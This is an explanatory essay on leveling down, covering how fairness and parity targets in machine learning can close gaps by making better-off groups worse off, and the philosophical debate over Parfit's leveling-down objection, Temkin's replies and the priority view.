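# Leveling down: how optimizers reduce inequality by making the better-off worse off

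## How a gap between parties can be closed

Leveling down is the reduction of inequality by making a better-off party worse off. Philosophers know it mainly from an objection that Parfit (1991) raised in *Equality or Priority?* to the view that inequality is bad in itself. It also happens in machine learning, when developers adjust a program to work equally well for different groups of people, and in law and employment, when a court or a company ends unequal treatment by taking a benefit from those who had it. In each setting, someone has measured a difference and promised to shrink it. Making the better-off party worse off does this as surely as helping the worse-off party, and is often easier.

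Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads scans for signs of cancer. The program finds 90% of the cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another, and the managers tell their engineers to make the two rates equal. (This case is hypothetical. An exploratory analysis in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no concerning disparities across the subgroups it covered, which included age, ethnicity and deprivation.) Such programs usually give each scan a risk score and flag every scan above a threshold. The engineers can try to find more cancers in the second group by lowering its threshold, which causes more false alarms, or by looking for better training data, which takes time and money. They can also close the gap by simply raising the first group's threshold, so that the program finds fewer cancers in that group.

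Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use an imaginary lung-cancer program to show how a gap can be closed by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. The program's recall, the share of real cancers it catches, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. The developers start with the Black patients whose "low risk" label is least certain and switch them to "high risk". This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and the developers stop when they can't accept any further loss of accuracy. They can close the remaining gap by switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Recall is then equal, but some white patients with cancer go without follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

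Engineers rarely choose such labels by hand. They leave the choice to an optimizer, which is any process that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective. Training algorithms, AI agents, and institutions pursuing a performance target are all optimizers. For a program that learns from data, the objective is usually to minimize the average loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse.

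Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, set out the two standard ways of adding equality to such an objective. A constraint forbids every option whose measured unfairness exceeds a tolerance ε:

minimize L(w) subject to Fair(w) ≤ ε

Here w stands for the settings of the model, L for its average loss and Fair for the measured unfairness. A penalty forbids nothing and charges for unfairness instead:

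minimize L(w) + λ · Fair(w)

Whether harming someone ever improves the score depends on the size of the penalty weight λ (Tanji and colleagues write it as 1/ν). A parity target is a constraint with ε at or near zero, which requires some measured quantity to be equal, or nearly equal, across the parties.

### Five options for the hospital

In this example, the hospital's two groups are the same size and have the same number of cancers, and the figures are cancers found per 100. Option A is the current program, and the other four are programs the engineers could switch to.

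| Option | Higher group | Lower group | Gap | Total | Change from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 | none |
| B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 170 | raises the lower group |
| C | 82 | 78 | 4 | 160 | lowers one group, raises the other |
| D | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 | lowers only the higher group |
| E | 65 | 65 | 0 | 130 | lowers both groups |

The menu ignores false alarms and treats each group as a single party, which is a simplification that matters later.

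An option is Pareto-dominated when another option is better for someone and worse for nobody. B dominates A because it finds ten more cancers in the lower group and no fewer in the higher group. It also dominates C, D and E, because it finds more cancers than each of them in both groups. No option dominates B. But if the managers rank the five options by gap alone, B comes fourth, and D and E tie for first, although E misses five more cancers than D in each group.

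A gap is the difference between two numbers, so it doesn't show how high or low either one is. Subtracting five from both leaves the gap the same. A proof in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) relies on the fact that shifting both groups' losses by the same amount doesn't change the gap between them.

Measures based on ratios have the same problem. Differential fairness, a common measure for groups that combine several traits (young white women, say), is the logarithm of the ratio of the best group's rate to the worst group's. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a model whose worst and best groups have rates of 0.50 and 0.60 with one whose worst and best groups have rates of 0.65 and 0.95. The second model has higher rates for both its worst and best groups, but it counts as less fair, with a score of about 0.38 against 0.18, where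 lower is fairer.

The gap alone doesn't determine the level at which the parties end up, so something else must, usually the rest of the objective. Suppose the engineers ask for as many cancers found as possible with a gap of exactly zero. The optimizer chooses D, which finds twenty fewer cancers than leaving the program alone. If they allow a gap of up to 10, it can choose B instead, and does. If (90, 90) had been an option, even the strict target would have done no harm. The damage therefore depends on the available options as well as the objective.

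Parity targets used in practice can also allow leveling down. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements. The settlement requires Meta to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience eligible to see it, and measures success by shares of views rather than counts. For gender, the measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each sex's share of the eligible audience's ad views and its share of this ad's views. The result must be below 10% for 91.7% of ads with at least 1,000 views.

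If men account for 4,000 of an ad's views and women for 6,000, but the eligible audience is half men and half women, the mismatch is 0.1. Meta could remove it by moving 1,000 views from women to men, or by withholding 2,000 views from women and giving men no more. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the settlement's terms allow the second method, "with no demographic group benefiting".

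Whether equalizing raises the worse-off party or lowers the better-off one can also depend on facts about the parties that the target doesn't include. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on how burdensome compliance is for them. In one example, compliance is more burdensome on average for group Y than for group X, and equalizing the two groups' compliance means strengthening Y's incentives. In another example with the same target, compliance is less burdensome on average for Y, which is the advantaged group, and equalizing means suppressing Y's compliance.

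### Three kinds of loss

Moving from A to D or to E is pure leveling down: the higher group loses and nobody gains.

Moving from A to C is harder to classify, because the before-and-after figures are the same whether or not the higher group's loss was needed. The program misses eight more cancers in the higher group and finds eight more in the lower. If B was available, the higher group's loss was an unnecessary loss, one that accompanies the worse-off party's gain but is not needed for it, since B gives the lower group even more and takes nothing from anyone. If B was not available, C may be a real trade-off, in which the lower group could gain only at the higher group's expense.

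Telling an unnecessary loss from a trade-off requires knowing what other results were attainable. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) plot the accuracy of the best-served group against that of the worst-served, and the best attainable pairs form a curve. Moving along the curve raises one group's accuracy and lowers the other's. At a point inside the curve, at least one group's accuracy could be higher without lowering the other's.

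Tanji and colleagues traced such a curve for a simple statistical classifier on three samples of US employment records, comparing men and women. As they varied the strength of a fairness penalty, the trained models moved well away from the curve in all three samples. For each model away from the curve, another model served one sex better and the other no worse. This is good evidence of waste, but it does not by itself show whether the penalty helped anyone.

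Authors use "leveling down" for all of this. Maheshwari and colleagues use it to mean harming the best-off group without improving the worst-off, which is the move from A to D. Zietlow and colleagues use it for lowering the best-performing groups, and describe their own finding, in which every group ends up worse off (the move from A to E), as "even more extreme". Mittelstadt and colleagues use it more broadly, to include losses that accompany gains, provided the loss is "not causally linked" to the gain. When they ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, the worse-off group did better and the better-off group did worse. They acknowledged that it was still an open question whether these were genuine cases of leveling down, since some could be real trade-offs.

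In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) sort models more finely, by how each group's accuracy differs from its accuracy under a well-tuned ordinary model. Either both groups gain, the better-off group loses while the worse-off gains (a compromise), both lose, or the gap widens. Measured against A, option C is a compromise, E harms both groups, and D is on the border between those two classes. The scheme cannot distinguish an unnecessary loss from a trade-off, because it compares each model with a single baseline and not with the other models that were possible.

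Evidence of leveling down needs at least this much sorting before it can support a conclusion, but much of the published evidence can't be sorted this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers tend to report the difference between two groups' rates without the rates themselves, so a reader cannot see who lost or whether anyone gained.

### Equal in what, and between whom

The hospital's parity target was for the rate of cancers found, but parity targets can apply to other rates too. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro criticized one that was already common and proposed two replacements.

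Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. A program meets it if it flags 12 of every 100 patients in each group, however many of them are ill. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (also called recall), so the program might flag 80 of every 100 patients with cancer in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the program might flag 80 of every 100 patients with cancer and 5 of every 100 without it in each group. If Ŷ is the decision, Y the truth and G the group, demographic parity requires Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G) to be the same for every group. Equal opportunity requires this of Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), and equalized odds requires it of both Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G) and Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G).

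If 10 in 100 patients have cancer in one group and 5 in 100 in the other, a perfect program flags 10 in the first group and 5 in the second. It violates demographic parity and satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, which was a large part of Hardt and colleagues' case for those two targets. But D and E also satisfy equal opportunity, and a program that never flags anyone satisfies all three targets because its rates are all zero.

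All three compare group averages, which can hide differences within a group. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could meet demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. Option B could have a similar problem. Suppose that each of the hospital's groups lives in two districts of equal size, and that under A the program finds 90 of every 100 cancers in both districts of the higher group and 70 in both districts of the lower. B raises the lower group's average to 80, which might mean 80 in each district, or 100 in one and 60 in the other. Either way the gap between the groups halves, but the uneven version leaves patients in one district worse off than under A. So B may not dominate A when the parties are the four districts, even though it does when they are the two groups.

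Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, make this precise with an index from economics, the variance of people's benefits divided by twice the square of the mean. The index is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. If each of the four districts counts as one individual, the index under A is about 0.008, all of it between groups. Under the uneven version of B, the between-group part falls to about 0.002, but the within-group part rises from zero to 0.014, so the total doubles to 0.016.

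Speicher and colleagues prove a general result about two models chosen under the same accuracy requirement, one with the least inequality between groups and one with the least overall inequality. Unless the two have equal inequality between groups, the first has more inequality within groups and more overall than the second.

They also tested the idea on COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They applied an existing method for equalizing false negative rates between white and non-white defendants and tightened it step by step. Inequality among white defendants rose almost the whole way, and inequality among all defendants rose over part of the range. The method was built to reduce inequality between groups, which was small from the start. For one standard classifier on the same records, inequality between groups never exceeded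 about 0.01, while overall inequality reached nearly 0.6.

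## The leveling-down objection to valuing equality

The leveling-down objection is an argument against telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself, whatever its effects. If that view is right, closing a gap always does some good, even when leveling down helps nobody and looks like pure waste.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection in a November 1991 lecture at the University of Kansas, published in 1995. In the printed text, he pointed to earlier versions in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Larry Temkin's *Inequality* (1993).

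### Inequality without effects

Parfit was discussing equality in how well off people are, in health, happiness, length of life or anything else that matters morally, rather than equality before the law or equal political rights. He used numbers to represent how well off each person is, and assumed that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it. The units therefore can't be money, since an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. He also assumed that nobody in his examples deserves more than anyone else.

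Inequality can cause conflict, damage the self-respect of those at the bottom, or put some people in the power of others. Someone who objects to inequality only because of these effects values equality as a means. Parfit used a case he called the Divided World, which removes these effects, to test whether a person objects to inequality itself.

Imagine that nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and that the two halves of the world's population don't know of each other. In one version of this world, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. (Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997), a shorter version of the lecture, uses 145.) The average is lower in the equal world, but someone may still think that world is better. That person can't appeal to envy or domination, because neither half affects the other. A telic egalitarian can explain the preference: the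 inequality is bad enough to outweigh the higher average.

Half the people rise from 100 to 140, so this is not a case of leveling down. The example shows how widely telic egalitarianism applies. If inequality is bad in itself, it shouldn't matter where or when the people live, and it is bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people are now.

### The argument step by step

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

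1. If inequality is in itself bad, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it happens.
2. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose and nobody gains.
3. A change of that kind is in no way for the better.
4. So inequality is not in itself bad.

In one of Parfit's examples, a natural disaster takes from the better-off everything they had beyond what others have, and nobody else receives any of it. The inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian must regard the disaster as in one way good. In a harsher example, some people can see and others are blind, and someone could end that inequality by destroying the eyes of the sighted. On the telic view, this would be in one way an improvement, although it would do nothing for the blind.

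Blinding people is terrible, so a reader who recoils from the example may be reacting to the act rather than to the resulting state of the world. No one causes the natural disaster, so a reader who sees nothing good in its outcome can't be reacting to a wrongful act.

Parfit also separated leveling down from redistribution. He imagined a genetic change after which every birth produces twins, one sighted and one blind, and a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted twin to the blind twin. Some people would find the policy horrific, but he was inclined to think it justified. The transplants would give the blind twins sight, whereas leveling down benefits no one.

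Leveling down may even harm the worse-off. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagined that some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, and that everyone then becomes completely blind. Among the hospital's options, this is like moving from A (90 and 70 cancers found) to E (65 and 65), while the natural disaster is like moving from A to D (70 and 70).

Nobody disputes that inequality can end in these ways, so a telic egalitarian has to deny one of the other two premises. It is hard to deny that the end of inequality is always good in one way, because telic egalitarians hold that inequality is bad "in itself". If its badness depended on how it ended, the badness would seem to come from something else. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin mentions a way around this, which is that equality might have value in some settings but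 none in others, such as a world where everyone is blind. He doesn't rely on this reply and accepts that leveling down does some good.

### Better in one respect, or better all things considered

Accepting this doesn't commit Temkin to the view that we should blind anyone. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and benefits to people. A pluralist can say that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, because it would remove an inequality, but much worse all things considered, because of what the sighted would lose. Parfit therefore warned critics that they have to show that there is nothing good about leveling down, not just that it would be wrong.

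Some egalitarians openly say that leveling down is good in one respect. Parfit quotes Christopher Ake, who wrote in 1975 that when a person suddenly comes into good fortune, it would, strictly speaking, be just to impose burdens on them to restore equality, although other values would override the claim of justice. Temkin believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is.

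Telic egalitarians disagree about whether leveling down can make an outcome better all things considered. Pure egalitarians care only about equality, so they prefer a world with everyone at 150 to one with half at 199 and half at 200. Parfit thought that equality could not plausibly be anyone's only value. Strong egalitarians also value benefits, but they think inequality is so bad that it can make an outcome worse on balance even when everyone is better off. Moderate egalitarians think that when greater inequality is worse for nobody, the gains to the better-off always outweigh it.

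The moderate view can seem trivial, since equality never outweighs the benefits in cases of that kind. Parfit replied that in these cases the inequality and the benefit grow together. If everyone is at 100 and half the people rise to 101, 110 or 200, each larger rise increases both. A moderate can therefore hold that the benefit always outweighs the inequality in these cases, but not in all others. For example, if half the people fell to 70 while the other half rose to 200, a moderate could call this worse than everyone at 100, although the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose.

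Parfit reports a possible counterexample from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If a very few people become much better off than everyone else, the total gain is small, but the inequality may be large if it is measured by how far each person falls below the best-off person. Parfit found it more plausible to compare people with, for example, the average, which keeps the loss of equality small. So the strength of the moderate position depends partly on how inequality is measured. One tiny group at the top can also widen the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, so that measure has the feature Kagan's example relies on.

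If we measure how well off each group is by the number of cancers found in it, these views rank the hospital's options differently. The table also includes utilitarians, who care only about the total.

| View | Best of the five options | Is D better than A in one respect? | Is D better than A all things considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B | No | No |
| Moderate egalitarian | B | Yes | No |
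| Strong egalitarian | B, C or D, depending on how much equality counts | Yes | Possibly |
| Pure egalitarian | D and E tie | Yes | Yes |

A moderate must choose B, which Pareto-dominates the other four. A strong egalitarian might choose C (82 and 78) over B (90 and 80), accepting a worse result for both groups to narrow the gap.

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, considers the pluralist answer definitive: equality is one value among several, so other values can outweigh a reason to level down. But Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, points out that egalitarians who give this answer must still concede that leveling down may improve matters in one respect, even if they deny that it ever improves them all things considered.

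Parfit argued in 2012 that the concession matters, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. If universal blindness has nothing in its favor, a theory that counts its equality as a good is mistaken, even if other considerations far outweigh that good. He was right. Pluralism doesn't explain what would be good about blinding everyone, even though it explains why egalitarians needn't do it.

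### Inequality as injustice

Deontic egalitarians think people should sometimes aim for equality, usually for reasons of justice, but not because inequality is bad in itself. If someone hands out goods and gives some people less than others, those people may have a complaint of unfairness. On Parfit's account, injustice of this kind always involves wrongdoing, so a deontic egalitarian may see nothing to regret, apart from the effects, when some people are born healthier or more talented than others.

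This view doesn't rank states of the world, so it doesn't imply that a natural disaster is good in one way. It also concerns what people ought to do, so its holders can attach conditions to the duty. They can say that there is reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse-off, or that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others but no claim to have the others brought down to theirs. Telic egalitarians can't add such a condition, because they think inequality is bad however it began and however it might end.

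Avoiding the objection this way limits what deontic egalitarians can say about the Divided World. Neither half of the population knows that the other exists, so nobody deliberately produced or maintained the inequality between them, and nobody did wrong. A deontic egalitarian therefore can't say that the world with half at 100 and half at 200 is worse than the world with everyone at 140. Anyone who thinks it is worse needs another explanation, such as the badness of inequality or a special concern for the people at 100.

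O'Neill denies that deontic egalitarians escape the objection so easily. He restates it as the claim that it would be absurd to have a reason to bring about equality when doing so makes everybody worse off. People with a duty to promote equality could have such a reason, for instance if wrongdoing caused an inequality and only leveling down would end it. O'Neill grants that someone could restrict the duty to leveling up, but he calls this a very peculiar version of the view, egalitarian only in an attenuated sense. The restriction does protect deontic egalitarians from O'Neill's version of the objection, which still applies to an unrestricted duty to equalize.

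O'Neill himself thinks inequality is bad because it creates stigma, domination and servility, and undermines healthy relations between people. None of this can happen between the halves of the Divided World, so he sees no egalitarian reason to prefer the equal version. But he thinks leveling down can be good in one way. Suppose an affluent, class-ridden society has half its people at 100 and half at 150, and becomes an equal society with everyone at 99. Everyone is worse off, but domination and servility have ended, and O'Neill thinks this could make the change better even on balance. His example is easier to accept than the natural disaster because people's relations have changed as well as their levels. For the same reason, it doesn't help telic egalitarians, who must find some good in the change even if relations stay the same.

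### The person-affecting claim

Many people would defend the premise that leveling down does no good by relying on the principle that one situation can't be better or worse than another unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin calls this principle the Slogan and argues that much of the objection's force comes from it. Parfit called much the same principle the Person-affecting Claim.

In that form, the Slogan is too weak for the objection. It rules out the strong egalitarian's view that an outcome can be worse on balance although it is worse for nobody. Moderates already agree that leveling down makes things worse on balance, so an argument against them has to cover single respects too. Temkin therefore reads the Slogan more strictly, and the argument becomes:

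- A change can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
- When the better-off lose and nobody gains, the change is not better for anyone in any respect.
- So leveling down is not better in any respect.

The strict Slogan is much stronger than the ordinary case against Pareto-dominated options, because it rules out giving D's equality any weight at all. On the ordinary case, the hospital's managers could reject D because A is better for one group and worse for neither, and still think that D's equality counts in its favor.

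The claim that leveling down is not better for anyone in any respect also needs a defense. The philosopher John Broome holds that inequality is bad for people even apart from its effects. If so, ending it might be in one way good for the worse-off. Parfit thought that this confuses two questions. The worse-off would certainly gain if they rose to the level of the others, but it doesn't follow that they would gain if the others fell to theirs. Before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, Parfit argued, a decline in the fortunes of people in America would not have made Europeans, who had never heard of them, better off.

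Temkin rejects the Slogan, partly because it conflicts with the belief that it is bad when wicked people fare better than good ones. He argues that without the Slogan, opponents of telic egalitarianism have only an "insistent denial" that equality has value when it is good for nobody. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan as a plausible moral principle and a suitable basis for the objection.

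Parfit thought the objection didn't depend on the Slogan. In his lecture he said that the person-affecting claim had less force than the objection and couldn't strengthen it. In 2012 he added that the objection assumes only that it would be in no way better if misfortunes made everyone equally badly off. A person can believe that keeping a promise or punishing a wrongdoer makes an outcome better, even when doing so benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in universal blindness.

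*Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox* gives Parfit some support on this point. It argues that making some people worse off with no gain to anyone is an ordinary and necessary part of moral practice, but that the leveling-down objection still has force against egalitarianism because egalitarianism involves disrespect for other values.

Parfit was right about the logic, since the four-step argument is valid without the Slogan, and people can be surer of their judgment about a case than of any general principle that would support it. But without the Slogan, the argument is much less persuasive to someone who doesn't share the judgment. Temkin thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, that some people are blind and others are not. If everyone were blind, that unfairness would be gone. Repeating that this would be no improvement gives him no reason to change his mind.

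Parfit's further reason is that egalitarians may have misdescribed their own beliefs. People who want wealth spread more evenly may really be concerned about the well-being of those who have least. That concern and a concern for equality support the same position on most policies, so it is hard to tell which one motivates someone. Leveling down makes it easier to tell, because it produces equality and does nothing for those who have least. A person who sees nothing good in it has some evidence that equality was never what mattered to them. Someone who, like Temkin, still sees something good in it can consistently remain a telic egalitarian.

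Parfit told his audience in 1991 that the leveling-down objection had great force but was not decisive. In 2012 he again said that it was not decisive, because it is "not absurd" to claim that an outcome would be in one way better if everyone became equally badly off. He still thought the objection was strong enough to make it worth asking whether people could defend egalitarian conclusions without holding that inequality is in itself bad.

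## Egalitarian replies and the priority view

Temkin accepts that leveling down does some good and argues that critics who find this absurd rely on a principle they should give up. Other egalitarians rewrite the principle of equality so that leveling down does not count as good in any way. Parfit defends replacing the principle with the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is and that equality has no value in itself.

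### Values that benefit nobody

Temkin holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that this unfairness is bad even when ending it would help nobody. To defend this view, he has to refute the Slogan, the claim that nothing is better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone.

He adapts one counterexample from Parfit. If a generation has children now and uses up its natural resources, the parents live better and their children live worse. If it conserves resources and waits a few years to have children, the parents live slightly less well and the children live as well as their parents. Most people think the second policy is better. But a child conceived years later is a different child, so the children born under the first policy would never have existed under the second. The first policy isn't worse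 for them, and it is better for their parents. If the Slogan were true, the first policy could not be worse in any respect.

A defender can restrict the Slogan to choices that leave the same people in existence. Leveling down is usually such a choice, since the same people exist whether or not the sighted go blind. Temkin objects that the restriction needs a justification beyond rescuing the Slogan, and his other main counterexample keeps the population fixed.

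Temkin compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to how well each group lived. In the second, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, so the Slogan implies that it is in no respect worse. Temkin expects most people to disagree, because they think it is bad if mass murderers fare better than saints.

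Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for the person who suffers it. Temkin finds this hard to believe if the saints live in a separate heaven and never hear of the sinners. He also changes the case so that there are only sinners, who fare even better than saints would deserve to. If this injustice has to be bad for someone, it must be bad for the sinners, who benefit from it. Broome denied that this case is unjust, because he thinks justice requires only that sinners fare worse than saints, and this world has no saints. Temkin answers that justice also concerns how well people fare in absolute terms, which is why we object to excessive punishment even when everyone guiltier gets something worse.

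Even if Broome is right, his reply does little to support the leveling-down objection, because the Slogan rules out less when more things count as good or bad for people. If an injustice that the saints never notice can be bad for them, an egalitarian can say that an inequality nobody notices is bad for the worse-off. Temkin raises the same difficulty for the theory that people are better off when they get what they most deeply want. Some people deeply want equality, so on that theory leveling down would be good for them in one respect.

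*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan by arguing that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights as good for people. The saints example depends on desert, which is not among these values.

Temkin's examples give good reason to doubt the Slogan as a universal rule, but much less reason to accept his view of equality, because a person can accept one value that benefits nobody without accepting every other such value.

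### How much equality can count

Temkin defends pluralism by pointing out that other ideals besides equality have terrible implications when pursued alone. Maximizing total welfare could require torturing an innocent person to give tiny benefits to enough other people. An absolute ban on punishing the innocent would forbid jailing an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives. Few people conclude from such cases that welfare and justice have no value. In *Equality, Priority, and Distributional Judgements* (2021), Subramanian similarly argues that leveling down is a difficulty only for egalitarians who value nothing but equality.

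The comparison with torture is imperfect, though. People who condemn the torture can still see that it benefits everyone else, but critics of leveling down say that nothing comparable counts in favor of everyone going blind.

The claim that leveling down is better "in one respect" can also affect what a pluralist should do. Suppose leveling down would reduce the welfare of the better-off by 20 units and keep a promise that benefits nobody. If keeping the promise is worth 15 units, leveling down is worse by 5 before equality is counted. Adding 10 units for the resulting equality makes it better by 5. So a pluralist who recognizes several values that benefit nobody can't assume that the harm will always outweigh the equality.

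Even without such complications, the weight of equality must stay below some limit if leveling down is never to be an improvement on balance. Gustafsson (2020) shows in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that one natural measure of inequality pushes this limit towards zero. The measure, which Temkin favors, is the sum of the welfare differences between every pair of people, excluding differences that are the worse-off person's own fault.

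Suppose one person in a population of n is at 2 and everyone else is at 1. The person at the top is one unit above each of the other n − 1 people, so the total inequality is n − 1. Lowering that person to 1 removes all the inequality and one unit of welfare. This makes things worse only if a unit of inequality counts for less than 1/(n − 1) of a unit of welfare, or less than a thousandth when n is 1,001. Since n can be as large as we like, equality ends up with almost no weight.

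Egalitarians can avoid this problem by measuring the average difference between people instead of the sum. If they also use average welfare, the limit in this example stays at one half, however large the population. Gustafsson notes that averaging gives up an idea Temkin found compelling, that it is worse if two people are unfairly badly off than if one is. But Temkin also worries that using the sum implies that tiny gaps in a large enough population are worse than extreme gaps in a smaller one.

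The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proposed to answer Temkin's worry by treating each pair of equals as a positive good. Gustafsson replies that this makes leveling down look even better, because lowering the person at the top creates n − 1 new pairs of equals. Moderate egalitarians therefore have good reason to use an average.

### Rewriting the principle of equality

Andrew Mason's conditional egalitarianism holds that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits someone. It can explain why the natural disaster in Parfit's example does no good at all. It also fits the reason many egalitarians would give for wanting to close a gap, which is to help the people at the bottom.

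Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, describes a two-step change that poses a problem for this condition. Option A on the hospital's menu has figures of 90 and 70, treated here as the welfare of the two groups. The first step moves the groups to 69 and 71, and the second moves both to 70, which is option D. The group that started lower gains at the first step, and the group that started higher gains at the second. Each step also narrows the gap, so a conditional egalitarian must say that each is better in respect of equality. But the same view does not count a direct move from A to D as better in that respect, because nobody gains.

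If equality counts for enough, the three options even form a circle. Suppose a point of gap counts 1.5 times as much as a point of welfare:

- Moving from 90 and 70 to 69 and 71 costs 20 points of welfare and closes 18 points of gap, which are worth 27. This is an improvement.
- Moving from 69 and 71 to 70 and 70 costs nothing and closes the last 2 points of gap. This is also an improvement.
- Moving from 70 and 70 back to 90 and 70 adds 20 points of welfare. The lost equality doesn't count, because D's equality benefited nobody compared with A. This is an improvement too.

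Whichever option is chosen, another is better.

Nils Holtug argued in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) that the conditional view does not plausibly escape the objection. He also proposed a more precise version, with a clause about how further benefits affect equality. *Positional conditional egalitarianism* finds inconsistencies in that version and proposes one that emphasizes impartiality. One impartial approach would compare positions and ignore which group occupies them. Since 71 at the top and 69 at the bottom is worse in both positions than 90 and 70, the first step would earn no credit, which would break the circle.

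A sudden jump would remain. The value of closing the 20-point gap doesn't count at all if both groups move from A to 70, but it counts in full if they move to 71, which raises the lower group by only one point. If equality matters because it benefits the worse-off, it would make more sense for the size of the benefit to matter too.

Another way to rewrite the principle starts from what it equalizes. Distributing something worthless equally seems to have no value, so a principle of equal welfare presupposes that welfare is good. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues, in Weber's summary, that egalitarians about any good must therefore think that more of it is better than less. They can then say that leveling down isn't better even in purely egalitarian terms, because it reduces welfare. Braynen and Christiano's *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, one of Subramanian's sources, also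 addresses the objection.

This makes it easy to rank equality at 90 above equality at 70, but leveling down replaces an unequal distribution with an equal one, and the principle needs a rule for comparing the two. One obvious rule ranks distributions by their total distance from the best attainable equal distribution, but it rewards leveling down. Suppose the best attainable equal distribution would put both groups at 75. Option A, at 90 and 70, is 15 points above that for one group and 5 below it for the other, for a total distance of 20. Option D, at 70 and 70, is 5 points below it for each group, for a total of 10, so the rule ranks D above A.

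Counting only shortfalls would fix this, since A falls short by 5 points and D by 10. But the rule would then treat 90 and 70 exactly like 900 and 70, which is odd for a measure of inequality. Defenders could instead stipulate that an option is always less unjust than any option it Pareto-dominates. This blocks leveling down, but it does so by appealing to the value of welfare, so the result looks a lot like pluralism presented as a single principle.

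O'Neill instead locates the value of equality in how people stand towards each other. This does not make equality a mere tool for some unrelated goal, O'Neill argues, because stigma, domination and servility violate an ideal of people living together as equals. Hausman (2015) similarly argues in *Equality Versus Priority* that unequal welfare matters because reducing it serves a commitment to equal moral status.

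This view is strongest when the inequality is one of status. O'Neill quotes Rawls's observation that not everyone can have the highest rank. If a nobleman loses his title, the commoners who had to defer to him gain some standing, so pure leveling down of status may be impossible. Eyesight and health are different, because one person's blindness doesn't improve another's sight. O'Neill's reply gives egalitarians no reason to see any good in leveling down eyesight or health, and most critics would count this in its favor.

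### The priority view

Parfit compared the priority view to the effect of altitude on breathing. People find it harder to breathe the higher they are, and they would find it just as hard if they were alone on the mountain. In the same way, prioritarians think it more important to help people who are badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off.

Stefánsson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, states the view formally. If w₁, …, wₙ are the welfare levels of n people, the value of the outcome is

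V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

where f is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Strictly increasing means that more welfare for anyone always raises the total. Strictly concave means that each further unit of welfare raises it by less than the one before. The square root is one such function. Raising someone from 16 to 25 adds 1 to the total, since the root rises from 4 to 5. Raising someone by the same nine units from 64 to 73 adds only about 0.54.

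Leveling down lowers some of the terms in this sum and raises none, so the total always falls, with no gain to offset even part of the loss. Parfit also liked the view's simplicity, because prioritarians, unlike egalitarians, don't have to decide which of two complicated patterns of inequality is worse.

Weber shows that the exact formula matters, because a looser reading of "benefits matter more the worse off people are" can still reward leveling down. In a simplified version of his example, Ann is at 40, and Bill and Carl are at 20. A careless prioritarian weights each person's whole gain or loss by where that person starts, using 25 per unit for anyone starting at 20 or below and 1 per unit for anyone starting at 40.

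First, Ann falls to 20, Bill falls to 19 and Carl rises to 40. Ann's loss counts 20, Bill's counts 25 and Carl's gain counts 500, so the change looks excellent. Then Bill and Carl both return to 20. Bill's gain counts 25 and Carl's loss only 20, so this looks like an improvement too. Yet everyone is now at 20, and the only overall change is that Ann has lost 20 units. Under the proper formula, Carl's rise and fall cancel out, as do Bill's fall and rise, leaving only Ann's loss.

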